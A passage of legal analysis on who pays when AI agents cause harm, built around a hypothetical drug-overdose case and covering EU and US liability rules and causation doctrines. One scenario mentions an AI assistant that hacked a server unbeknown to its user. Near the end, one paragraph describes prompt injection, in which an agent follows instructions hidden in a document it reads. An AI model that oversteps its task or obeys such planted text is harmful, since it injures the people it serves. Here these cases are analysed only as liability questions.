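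A developer that makes a major update in 2027 to an AI model it first released in 2025 could bring that model under the new rules. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), treat a substantially modified product as new from the time of the modification, including when the modification comes from a software update or the system's own continuous learning.

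The Directive counts software as a product, whether a clinic installs it or uses it over the internet. UK product liability law probably does not cover pure software. Information is not a product, so a publisher is not strictly liable for an error in an e-book about drug doses.

In the dosing case, the deployer is the manufacturer of the prescribing application and the developer is the manufacturer of one of its components. The deployer is liable for a defective component that it integrated into the application, and the component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the application defective. Components include "related services", the digital services a product needs for one of its functions. One example in the recitals is live traffic data in a navigation system. The dose-checking service is similar, so its provider would probably count as a component manufacturer, but a company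 that only published a table of dose limits probably would not.

The deployer is liable for the dose checker because the deployer chose to connect it. If the application only had an open interface and the clinic connected its own dose checker, the deployer would not be liable for that service. Under the recitals, making a connection technically possible does not amount to consenting to it.

A company that substantially modifies someone else's product, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one. Retraining a customer-service model to prescribe drugs might qualify. Turning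 off a cap with a switch the manufacturer supplied probably would not, because the manufacturer should have foreseen that someone would use it.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A warning cannot by itself make up for a dangerous design, and manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration. This helps the patient, because a clinician who approves prescriptions all day will predictably stop reading some of them. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. For a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm or the dose checker, a court has to consider whether it failed to do so.

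The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, such as a rule requiring logging functions.

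If the claimant has established a defect, and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. In technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely for the court to presume it. Someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works to show that proof is difficult. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

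How much the broader presumption helps depends on the country. According to the recitals, national courts often require a high degree of probability, and where they do, "likely" is a significantly lower standard. In Ireland, where civil courts already use the balance of probabilities, the presumption may change little.

If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover all of it from any one of them. A company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. A third party's act or omission that contributed to the damage does not reduce the company's liability either. The recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a security weakness. The injured person's own carelessness can reduce the award, for example if they failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

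The Directive protects only individuals, and it covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses or data leaks. Heyneman could not use it to recover the money he lost in Davos. It would not help any of the victims in Singapore's example either, although the argument from blameless harm was strongest there. The cloud provider is a company, and its customers lost money because of a leak.

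### The dosing case under the Directive

Suppose the clinic is in a member state that has transposed the Directive, and the prescribing application is new enough to be covered. The patient's best claim is against the deployer. People are entitled to expect an application that prescribes drugs to block a tenfold overdose, so the missing cap probably makes the application defective. The patient does not have to show that switching off the cap was careless. An overdose is typical of this defect, so the court presumes causation. The deployer could not rebut that presumption, because the cap would have blocked the dose. The deployer would owe the full €100,000 even though the clinician also failed to read the prescription.

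The claim against the developer is weaker. The patient has to show that the model itself was defective, and people may not be entitled to expect a general-purpose model to notice every unusual dose. The developer also has a special defence for component makers if it can prove that the deployer's design made the application defective, and it would point to the missing cap as evidence.

Even if the model was defective, the developer could still avoid liability because the defect did not cause the harm. If the clinic's staff dismiss most dose queries without thinking, as in the earlier example, a query would probably have made no difference, and the developer would owe nothing. The rule about third parties does not prevent this, because it applies only when the defect and the third party's conduct both caused the damage. Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide whether the developer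 was careless, but it must still decide whether a better model would have helped, as it would in negligence.

The clinic is not a manufacturer unless it built the application for its own use. The patient would have to sue the clinic for negligence under national law, which the Directive leaves in place.

The Directive can help establish causation in the two-source variant, where neither tool provider is liable under the but-for test. If the deployer integrated both tools, both errors are defects in the same application. The right comparison is with an application that has neither error, which would not have caused an overdose. The deployer is therefore liable, and the overlapping causes matter only when the companies divide the loss. This is a better reason for grouping the errors than the "common design" that American courts sometimes imagined, because one company actually put the parts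 together.

The second-agent variant does not benefit in the same way, because the two agents belong to different deployers and are therefore separate products. The Directive does not define the "causal link", so a court that relied strictly on the but-for test could still clear the first deployer. The court would need something like the NESS test to avoid that result.

The Directive makes compensation more likely when nobody was at fault, but does not guarantee it. If the wrong dose looked normal and no available system could reasonably have been expected to catch it, the application might not be defective. Even if it was, the manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence.

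### Developers and deployers in American proposals

A bill before Congress takes a similar approach. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025. It would let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Only the last involves strict liability, but all four require the claimant to prove proximate cause.

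The bill is much more lenient toward deployers. They are liable in their own right only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. If a deployer did neither, and the developer is before the court and can pay, the court must dismiss the claim against the deployer. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer is liable in its place. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer, according to Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

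The bill's terms are misleading in the dosing case. Under the bill, anyone who designs or codes an AI system is a developer, so the company that built the prescribing application would probably be one too. The clinic, which uses the system, would be the "deployer". Approving a prescription without reading it is careless, but it is neither a substantial modification nor intentional misuse. The clinic would therefore not be liable under the bill, though it probably would be under state negligence law.

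The AI LEAD Act goes further than the EU Directive in some respects. It covers financial losses, so the cloud customers in Singapore's example might have a claim. It also bars developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, which might make the developer's €5,000 limit unenforceable even between the two companies. The Directive protects only the injured person from such terms.

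Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of another bill in October 2026. It is called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This would help people like the patient, who have no contract with the developer. Trahan's news release, distributed by Targeted News Service, describes the bill as covering harms caused by developers' agents, so a claimant would still have to connect the injury to an agent. A great deal would depend on whether a developer's "agents" include those that other companies build on its model. (A separate bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would add criminal liability for hacking by agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for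 their models' actions, lawmakers say*.)

### Can developers answer for uses they did not foresee?

Developers object that they cannot predict everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Some in the Singapore group thought developers should be expected to guard only against general risks, such as hallucination, while deployers handled the risks of a particular use. A US federal framework described by The Fulcrum also opposes holding developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools.

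One reply is that a developer can prepare for the cost of accidents without foreseeing each one. Car insurers do this by estimating how many drivers will crash, even though they cannot predict which ones. A developer could raise its prices to cover expected claims, or forbid uses it considers too risky. Some members of the Singapore group added that everybody already knows agents behave unpredictably, so companies that sell them have accepted that risk.

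This works well for common errors such as wrong doses, but not for rare or entirely new kinds of harm, where there are no past claims to learn from. Describing the risk as "something unexpected" does not help a developer decide what to test or how much to charge. The developer's responsibility is also much more debatable for misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a poisoning, than for ordinary use, such as a clinic using it to renew prescriptions as its makers intended.

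### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and modify them. These developers cannot monitor every copy, switch off a dangerous one or make people install an update. They may also earn nothing from the use that causes harm. Strict liability could therefore discourage companies from publishing weights, which would leave more control with the few that keep their models private.

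The ARCH Act would still make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm from published weights and models derived from them. This liability would last for five years after release and cover only reasonably foreseeable harm. The argument is that publishing weights is a choice, and that a developer who cannot recall a model should be more cautious before releasing it. But limiting liability to foreseeable harm brings back the question of what the developer should have known, which strict liability was meant to avoid.

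The EU Directive, by contrast, exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, but the people who wrote it are not. If the deployer in the dosing case had used a free research model, the patient could still sue the deployer, but the Directive would not make anyone further up the chain share the cost. The exemption applies only to software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute, so a model with a restrictive licence might not qualify. A model that a company supplied for a price would not qualify either.

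### Weaker incentives for deployers and users

If the developer always pays, the clinic has less reason to read its prescriptions. The Singapore group called this a moral hazard, meaning people take more risks when someone else bears the cost. Some members also worried that strict liability would treat a developer that invested in safety the same as one that did not.

The second worry is weaker than it looks, because a developer with a safer model will usually cause fewer injuries and pay fewer claims than a competitor under the same rule. But that developer can no longer defend itself by showing that it was careful, which matters most to a small company that one unlucky accident could ruin.

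The worry about users depends on how lawmakers write the rule. Strict liability for the developer can exist alongside negligence liability for the clinic, as it does under the Directive. The ARCH Act exempts deployers and users only from the liability it creates, so the patient could still sue them under other laws. The AI LEAD Act's rule for dismissing deployers is more concerning, although state law may fill the gap. Pearson (2026) wants to shield end users from negligence claims because AI is too complex and unpredictable for them. That is reasonable for someone like Alice, who could not have known that her assistant would hack a server, but much less so for a clinic that employs trained professionals to check an agent's work.

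### Losses that nobody can pay

Liability works best when the defendant can pay. If a company worth €10 billion causes €500 billion of damage, its victims recover at most a small fraction of their losses. The threat of a lawsuit also deters less, because the company loses everything whether the damage is €20 billion or €500 billion. Insurance might not help, since an insurer could also go bankrupt or refuse to cover such a large and uncertain risk.

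The ARCH Act imposes liability for disasters of this size but does not require developers to carry insurance. Weil would charge companies for the risk before the disaster happens, by requiring insurance and letting courts award extra damages in smaller cases that resulted from the same kind of failure. Suppose that each time a certain failure happens, it has a one in 100,000 chance of causing €100 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of €1 million. If each failure leads to one ordinary lawsuit, the court would add about €1 million to the award, even if the claimant had lost only €100,000. The developer would then have a reason to fix the failure while the damage was still small.

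This solution is clever, but nobody can reliably estimate a one in 100,000 chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were one in a million, the extra damages would be ten times too high. The solution also requires smaller accidents that share a cause with the larger one, and some disasters might happen without any smaller accidents first. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so they would have to change the rules on when to award them.

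The Singapore group considered more modest ways to limit the cost of strict liability. Lawmakers could confine it to high-risk uses or sales to consumers, cap the damages, or cover only people within one or two steps of the company in the chain. A cap would make insurance easier to buy, but the most seriously injured people would have to bear part of their loss themselves. A two-step limit would rule out the patient's claim against the developer, because the deployer and the clinic are both between them.

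The group recommended neither system. Most members thought existing common law could deal with many cases, and they advised against new product liability laws without further study. They also suggested that one company could pay the victim first and recover the money from the others later. This would spare the patient a long dispute about training data and missing caps, but someone would still have to choose which company pays, which the group expected to be difficult.

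## The view that responsibility should be shared when the cause cannot be traced

Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but must still connect the overdose to a particular company's product. Sometimes the evidence for that connection no longer exists. Courts faced this problem long before AI, in cases about gunshots, prescription drugs and asbestos, and occasionally let victims recover damages from wrongdoers who may not have caused the harm. Some scholars and lawmakers would allow the same in cases of harm done by AI.

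In one version of the dosing case, the agent can look up doses in either of two tools, and normally queries only the one that responds faster. Both providers carelessly let the same wrong figure, 50 milligrams, into their data. A server failure then destroys the interaction log. The clinic and the deployer were careless too, but both are bankrupt and uninsured, so the patient needs to recover damages from the tool providers. Each provider replies that there is only a 50% chance the dose came from its tool. The ordinary rules require the patient to show a probability above 50%, so neither provider is liable, although one of them almost certainly supplied the dose.

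### One unknown cause or several causes

A lost log does not always create this problem. In the original dosing case, all four lapses contributed to the overdose, and the patient may be able to prove them from other evidence. The deployer's settings show that the cap was off, and the dose checker's database still contains the old limits. Tests can show that the model copies implausible doses, and the clinic's records may show that a clinician approved forty prescriptions in two minutes. If the patient proves all four, each is a but-for cause, and no special rule is needed.

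Whether one part or several caused a harm depends on how the parts are arranged. When a prescription has to pass several safeguards in turn, an overdose usually means that all of them failed. But when an agent picks one of several interchangeable parts, only the part it picked caused the harm, and the log may be the only record of which one that was. The same is true when an application sends each request to one of several developers' models.

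Without the log, a court may not know whether one tool or both supplied the dose, because the agent might have queried both that day. This may not matter in an American court. If both tools supplied the dose, section 27 of the third *Restatement* makes each error a cause. If only one did, the patient can use a rule that California's highest court developed in a case about two hunters.

Other losses grow with each contribution. Suppose an agent buys too much stock for a month because two tools overestimate demand. Each tool caused part of the loss, but nobody can tell how much. Stapleton reports that American courts often treat such a loss as a single injury and make each wrongdoer liable for all of it, while English courts roughly estimate each one's part.

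### Two hunters

The Supreme Court of California decided *Summers v. Tice* in 1948. Three men were hunting quail when a bird flew up between Charles Summers and the other two, who both fired towards him from 75 yards away. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and the pellet that caused it must have come from one gun or the other.

The court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the shot. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss. The court put the burden on the hunters because both had been careless towards Summers, and together they had put him in the position of having to say which of them had hit him. It also relied on *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient injured while unconscious in surgery could call on everyone involved in the operation to explain what had happened.

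Almost every American state now accepts some version of this rule. Connecticut did so in the Supreme Court of Connecticut's *Connecticut Interlocal Risk Management Agency v. Jackson* (2019). Three teenagers explored an abandoned mill at night, smoked about five cigarettes each and threw the burning ends on the wooden floor. The mill burned down, and the fire destroyed a public sewage line along with any evidence of whose cigarette had started it. The court set three conditions for shifting the burden of proof:

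1. All the defendants were careless.
2. The claimant has sued everyone who could have caused the harm.
3. The defendants acted at about the same time and created the same kind of risk.

The two tool providers meet the first condition because we assumed that both were careless. In a real case, carelessness could be the hardest part to prove. The rule makes up for missing proof of causation but not of fault, so it does not help a patient whose only evidence of carelessness was in the lost log. The providers also meet the third condition because both offered the same wrong figure to the same agent.

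The second condition is less certain, because a language model can produce a figure that neither tool supplied. If the model might have invented the 50 milligrams, the patient would have to sue the developer too and prove that it was careless. That is unlikely here, because the model would have had to invent the same figure that both tools contained. But if the tools had contained two different errors and the prescription matched neither, the rule would probably not apply. The bankrupt companies matter less, because their lapses let the wrong dose through whichever tool it came from and so are not competing explanations of its source.

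The American Law Institute's third *Restatement* words the rule slightly differently, shifting the burden of proof when the victim "cannot reasonably be expected to prove" who caused the harm. That would cover a patient who never had access to the log.

Canada has a similar rule. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Clements v. Clements* (2012), a man drove an overloaded motorcycle too fast in wet weather. A nail fell out of the rear tyre, the motorcycle crashed, and his wife suffered a serious brain injury. The trial judge thought she could not prove that the crash would have been avoided if he had been careful, but held him liable for contributing to the risk. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because that approach generally applies only when there are several wrongdoers. Hughes and Karmel quote the rule's two conditions: the loss would not have happened without the group's negligence,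 and the victim cannot prove that any one member was a but-for cause because each can blame another. The tool providers fit this description. Read literally, it might even cover the two-source variant, in which the log survives and shows that both tools supplied the dose.

### Market shares

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California ruled on a case about DES, a drug doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but only after ten years or more. By then Judith Sindell could not find out which company had made her mother's pills. The two hunters were the only people who could have shot Summers, but about 200 companies had made DES and only five were parties to the appeal, so it was quite possible that none of the five had made the pills.

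The court also refused to treat the companies as a group with a common plan, since relying on one another's tests and marketing was normal in the industry. An earlier federal case had suggested that all six American makers of blasting caps might share responsibility, because they had left some safety work to their trade association. The California court thought this reasoning unsuitable for 200 companies whose standards came largely from the government.

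The court created a new rule instead. If the victim sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the DES, each pays a part of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

Dividing liability by each company's share of queries would work for an agent that draws on a dozen companies, all reselling copies of the same faulty dose table. Billing records often survive when the interaction log is lost. If they show that one reseller answered 30% of the agent's queries, it would pay €30,000 of the €100,000 owed to the patient.

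Market-share liability would work badly for language models. Every maker of the drug DES used an identical formula, so a company's share of sales was a fair estimate of its share of the harm. Models make different mistakes at different rates. Suppose an application sends 80% of its prescriptions to model A, which gets one dose in 100,000 wrong, and 20% to model B, which gets one in 10,000 wrong. In a million prescriptions, A makes about 8 errors and B about 20. A's developer would pay 80% of each loss even though A causes only 29% of the errors.

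A court could divide the loss by expected errors instead. But then there is a 71% chance that model B caused any particular overdose, which meets the ordinary civil standard of proof, so B's developer might have to pay everything. English courts have sometimes reasoned this way. The UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) describes a "doubles the risk" test, which lower courts have used when a worker with lung cancer had both smoked and breathed asbestos.

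American states also disagree about how to calculate the shares. According to *In Re Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether Litigation*, a 2009 decision, many states presume that all the defendants have equal shares. A defendant can prove that its share was smaller, and the others then pay more, so that the victim still recovers everything. If four developers are liable and one proves a share of 10%, the other three pay 30% each. This rule would reward a developer for keeping good records of how much its customers use its model.

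### Asbestos and liability for risk

English law took a different approach to mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. A single fibre may trigger it, usually decades before anyone notices. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the victims had breathed asbestos in several jobs. One of them, Mr Matthews, worked five or six weeks at an asbestos pipe factory and later spent years in another company's plant. Nobody could tell which job had caused his disease. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, let the victims recover damages from any employer that had carelessly and materially increased the risk.

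The judges tried to keep this exception narrow. They distinguished it from *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), in which a premature baby went blind. A doctor had carelessly allowed the baby too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have caused the blindness, and the claim failed. In the House of Lords case *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), Lord Hoffmann explained that the exception applies only if the rival causes worked through the same mechanism.

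The tool providers satisfy that condition, because a wrong figure in either database would have reached the prescription in the same way. The condition would be harder to satisfy if the possible causes were a faulty database, a hallucination and a hacker who altered the record. That situation looks like *Wilsher*, unless a court describes the mechanism very broadly, as "a wrong number reached the prescription". It is hard to predict which description a court would choose. Lord Phillips complained in *Sienkiewicz* that two of the leading judges in *Fairchild* had never explained why the exception should stop at similar causes.

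The *Fairchild* exception is also harder to apply when a log has been lost. Lord Rodger thought the exception was for cases in which only science could identify the cause, and science could not yet do so. Which tool the agent queried is not a scientific question, since the log would have settled it. *Fairchild* would fit better if the log survived but nobody could explain the model's behaviour. For example, the log might show that the model read two misleading documents before raising the dose, but not which of them influenced it.

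*Barker* also changed how much each wrongdoer pays. Mr Barker had breathed asbestos while working for two careless employers, one of which had since become insolvent, and while working carelessly for himself. The House of Lords decided that each employer was liable only for its share of the risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that someone who certainly caused harm should not pay less because others caused it too, but that this rule does not apply to someone who only might have caused it.

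This left victims with less compensation when some of their employers were insolvent. In one of the other appeals, insolvent shipyards accounted for 83% of Mr Patterson's exposure, so his family could recover only about 17% of the damages from the two solvent employers. Parliament responded within months with section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, which makes each responsible employer liable for the whole loss, but only for mesothelioma. English courts have continued to divide damages by risk for other diseases, as they did for lung cancer in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016).

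An AI claim would therefore probably follow *Barker*. If the surviving billing records show that the agent sent 60% of its queries to the first provider's tool and 40% to the second's, and both tools contained the error, the first provider would owe €60,000 and the second €40,000. If the second provider is insolvent, the patient loses €40,000. Under the rule for the two hunters, the first provider would owe the full €100,000.

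### Paying for harm that someone else caused

All these rules can make people pay for harm they did not cause. One of the two hunters held liable to Summers did not shoot him in the eye. Justice Richardson, who dissented in *Sindell*, objected that a drug company might have to pay even though it was much more likely than not to have had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury.

*Sienkiewicz* is a more extreme example. Enid Costello worked at a factory that exposed her to small amounts of asbestos, which raised her risk of mesothelioma by 18%, from 24 cases in a million to 28.39. The rest of her risk came from asbestos in the general environment. If the added risk is a fair guide, there was only about a 15% chance that the factory caused her disease. The UK Supreme Court still held the employer liable, and the 2006 Act required it to pay all the damages.

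The usual reply is that somebody will suffer an injustice whatever the court does. If the claim fails, the whole loss falls on the victim, the one person who did nothing wrong. In *Fairchild*, Lord Bingham thought this was much worse than making a careless employer pay for harm it might not have caused. He also pointed out that if such claims failed, an employer could avoid all mesothelioma claims by hiring only people whom others had already exposed to asbestos.

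Dividing liability by risk weakens the objection. If one tool causes 60% of all wrong doses and its provider pays 60% of every claim, the provider pays roughly the right total, even though some of that money goes to people its tool did not harm. But this works only when there are many similar claims and someone can measure each provider's share of the risk, so it does not help a small company that faces a single ruinous claim.

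The reply also depends on the assumption that every defendant was careless and the victim has nobody else to sue. In the original dosing case, the patient can recover everything from a solvent clinic that was certainly a cause of the overdose, so there is little reason to make a tool provider pay for an overdose it may not have caused. Special rules are much easier to justify when the parties known to have caused the harm cannot pay, as in the lost-log version.

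### Common-enterprise liability

David Vladeck, an American law professor and former consumer protection official, proposed a broader rule in *Machines Without Principals* (2014) for driverless cars that crash for reasons nobody can explain. He suggested treating the companies that design, program and build such a car as a common enterprise. Each company would be liable for the whole loss, and the victim would not have to show which of them was at fault.

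In the lost-log version, the developer and both tool providers would each owe the patient €100,000. The patient would not have to rule out a hallucination, because the developer belongs to the enterprise too. The possible causes would not have to work through the same mechanism either.

American courts already make companies share responsibility in some consumer protection cases, but mostly when the companies are really one business, with the same owners, offices and staff. An agent's suppliers are usually separate companies, and some may not know that the agent exists. A provider that charges one cent per query could owe €100,000 for harm caused by another company's model. The rule would be fairer if it covered only companies that had agreed to supply the agent, since they could at least charge for the risk and choose their partners.

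Shared liability for unexplained harm would give suppliers a reason to insist that their partners keep logs. But it could also tempt a company to discard a log showing that its own component failed. If four solvent companies shared a €100,000 loss equally, that company would pay €25,000 without the log and the full amount with it. The rule would therefore need a penalty for missing records, such as letting the court assume that a company's missing records would have shown it was at fault.

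### The European Union's withdrawn presumption

The European Commission tried something more modest. Its proposed AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, would have left national negligence rules in place but helped victims prove causation. A court would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if the victim showed three things:

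1. The defendant breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage.
2. It was reasonably likely that the breach influenced the output.
3. The output led to the damage.

The defendant could have rebutted the presumption. For systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation was excessively difficult to prove.

In the lost-log version, the patient could show that each tool provider breached such a duty and that each error was reasonably likely to have influenced the prescription. Neither provider could prove that the agent had queried the other tool, so both would probably be liable. That is the same result as for the two hunters, but the patient would not have to sue everyone who might have caused the harm.

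The clinician's approval could have defeated this claim, because the proposal's recitals excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human then made the decision that caused the damage. The providers would have argued that the agent only recommended a dose. The patient would have replied that the agent issued the prescription, and that clicking "approve" without reading is hardly a decision about the dose.

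In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Industry groups had argued that the proposal was unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive, which has its own presumptions about defects and causation. But that Directive does not cover companies, or people whose losses are purely financial, such as Heyneman after Davos. The proposal could also have helped them where national law allowed the claim.

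### Insurance and compensation funds

A fund can pay the victim without finding out who caused the harm. The UK set one up in 2014 for people with mesothelioma who cannot trace a former employer or its insurer. Insurance companies pay for it through a levy. The United States has a similar programme for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine protects against. The programme presumes that the vaccine caused certain injuries if they appear soon after vaccination.

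In 2017, the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund for damage the insurance did not cover. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 uses insurance alone. If a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

A fund for medical agents could be cheap. If agents issued 10 million prescriptions a year and caused 20 overdoses costing €100,000 each, a levy of 20 cents per prescription would cover the losses. A patient would have to show that the agent's prescription caused the injury, but would not have to establish whether the wrong figure came from a tool, the model or the record.

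A flat levy would charge careful and careless suppliers the same amount, so it would do little to make agents safer. The fund could charge more to suppliers whose components fail more often, but then it would have to find out which components had failed. It could do this slowly, using evidence from many accidents, after paying the patient.

A fund only for AI is also difficult to justify. A patient might receive €100,000 because an AI agent copied the wrong dose, while another with the same injury would receive nothing because a clinician made the same mistake by hand without being careless. New Zealand avoids this by compensating people for almost all accidental injuries, including many caused by medical treatment, regardless of fault. In exchange, injured people generally give up the right to sue for compensation.

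## Does the act of an AI agent, a user or an attacker break the chain?

Dividing a loss by risk, or paying it from a fund, helps when nobody can tell who caused the harm. When everyone knows what happened, defendants can admit their own mistake but argue that someone else's later act broke the causal chain. The developer in the dosing case could argue that a clinician approved the prescription. In the attacker variant, all four parties could blame the outsider who altered the record. The deployer and the clinic could also say that the agent wrote the prescription by itself.

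A later act by an AI agent, a user or an attacker is an intervening act. Most intervening acts leave the earlier party liable. One that relieves the earlier party of liability is a superseding cause, and lawyers traditionally say it "breaks the chain of causation". The phrase is a little misleading, because the earlier mistake is still a but-for cause of the harm and the dispute is about the scope of liability.

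### Deliberate acts and foreseeable risks

Hart and Honoré thought that responsibility for a harm normally stops at a free, deliberate and informed human act. In their example, A throws a lit cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. If an ordinary breeze carries the flames into a forest, A caused the forest fire. If the flames are dying out when B deliberately pours petrol on them, and the fire then spreads to the forest, the cause is B's act rather than A's.

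Under this rule, a person's act does not break the chain if they acted under a threat or in an emergency, because they did not act freely, or if they did not know the relevant facts, because they were not informed. A careless act does not break it either, because a careless person does not mean to cause the harm. English criminal courts still use a version of this rule, as the House of Lords did in *R v Kennedy* (2007), and American tort courts once used something similar. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a railway's tank car derailed and spilled petrol. A man named Duerr struck a match, and the explosion injured Watson. Duerr said he was lighting a cigar, but there was evidence that he wanted to start a fire. Kentucky's highest court thought the railway could be liable if Duerr had been careless, but not if he had acted maliciously.

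Under the rival rule, defendants are liable only for harm that came from the danger that made their conduct careless. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that nobody could reasonably have known this oil would burn on water, although it would obviously make a mess. The Privy Council held that the company operating the ship was not liable for the fire.

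*Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970) applied similar reasoning to deliberate acts. Seven boys from an institution for young offenders were on an island with three officers, who went to bed and left them unsupervised. The boys took a yacht to escape and damaged another. They acted freely, but the House of Lords held that the Home Office could still be liable, because an escape by boat was what the officers were there to prevent. But Lord Reid thought a later human act would usually break the chain unless it had been very likely to happen.

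The third *Restatement* has no such limit. Section 29, its rule on scope of liability, is this risk rule, and section 34 applies it even when someone else's act or a force of nature also contributed to the harm. A court using section 34 in *Watson* could hold the railway liable whatever Duerr intended, because the main danger of spilled petrol is that it might catch fire.

Hart and Honoré could accept the result in *Dorset Yacht* because they recognised that the law sometimes holds people liable for giving others the opportunity to do harm. But they treated this as a separate ground of liability, while under the *Restatement* it is an ordinary case.

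### A clinician who does not read the prescription

The clinic's lapse in the original dosing case does not break the chain under either rule. The clinician approved the dose freely but did not know that it was wrong, so the approval does not meet Hart and Honoré's test for breaking the chain. Under the risk rule, a cap on doses is useful partly because clinicians miss errors, so the deployer cannot excuse itself by pointing to a lapse that the cap should have guarded against.

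In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a contractor had put up an inadequate barrier around a road excavation. A driver who had forgotten to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, crashed through the barrier and hit a worker. New York's highest court held that the contractor could be liable because it should have kept cars out of the excavation, and that it did not matter why this one had left the road.

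The developer has a slightly better argument. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords based a manufacturer's duty to consumers partly on nobody having a reasonable chance to inspect the product before it reached them. The clinician did have that chance, but later English courts have considered whether the manufacturer could reasonably expect an inspection that would reveal the problem. A developer that knows how readily people approve an AI system's suggestions cannot count on such an inspection, unless perhaps the deployer promised that a clinician would check every dose.

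A user who knows about the danger may break the chain. In *Taylor v Rover* (1966), an employer kept a badly hardened chisel in use after learning that it was dangerous. A splinter from it later injured a worker's eye, and the manufacturer was not liable. Suppose the clinic had noticed last month that the agent was letting overdoses through, but kept using it because the waiting list was long. The deployer could argue that the clinic's informed decision had replaced the deployer's mistake as the cause of the harm. The patient could answer with the risk rule, because busy clinics predictably put up with faulty software. The UKJT's approach to misuse also depends largely on what the developer could foresee.

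### An outsider who alters the record

The two rules lead to different results in the attacker variant. An outsider who changes the dose to hurt the patient acts freely, deliberately and with full knowledge. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, the outsider alone caused the overdose, so the patient would have a claim only against a criminal whom the police may never find. The rule would be harder to apply to a thief who scrambled the records to hide a theft, because the thief might not have known that anyone would take the wrong dose.

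Under the risk rule, the answer can differ for each party. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief came in and stole some jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because the risk of theft was the reason to lock the door. Similarly, if the clinic let all its staff share one password, that was careless because it could let an intruder in, so an intruder's act would not break the chain for the clinic.

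It is less clear whether the attack falls within the risk that made it careless to switch off the cap. If the risk was that a mistaken dose might reach a patient, the attack looks like a different danger. If the risk was that any dangerously high dose might get through, it includes the attack. The second description seems better, since a cap blocks a high dose wherever it came from.

English courts might still hesitate to hold the deployer liable. In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), a council's workmen broke a water main and damaged a house. The tenant moved out, squatters moved in, and the Court of Appeal did not make the council pay for the damage the squatters did. Criminals often steal medical records or hold them to ransom, but they are much less likely to change a dose unnoticed. The patient would probably recover damages from the deployer more easily under section 34 than under Lord Reid's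 test.

Prompt injection attacks on AI agents are common enough that developers should plan for them. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. A developer that sells a model for reading strangers' documents but never tests it against hidden instructions is careless because someone may write them, so the attacker's intent should not excuse the developer.

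### An agent that nobody can sue

Hart and Honoré's rule is about human acts, so it does not cover an AI agent. Extending it to agents would take responsibility away from the companies without passing it to anyone else. When B pours petrol on A's flames, the rule moves responsibility from A to B, who can pay for the burnt forest. An agent can resemble B in choosing its own means, with plenty of information and nobody forcing its choice, but it cannot pay for the harm.

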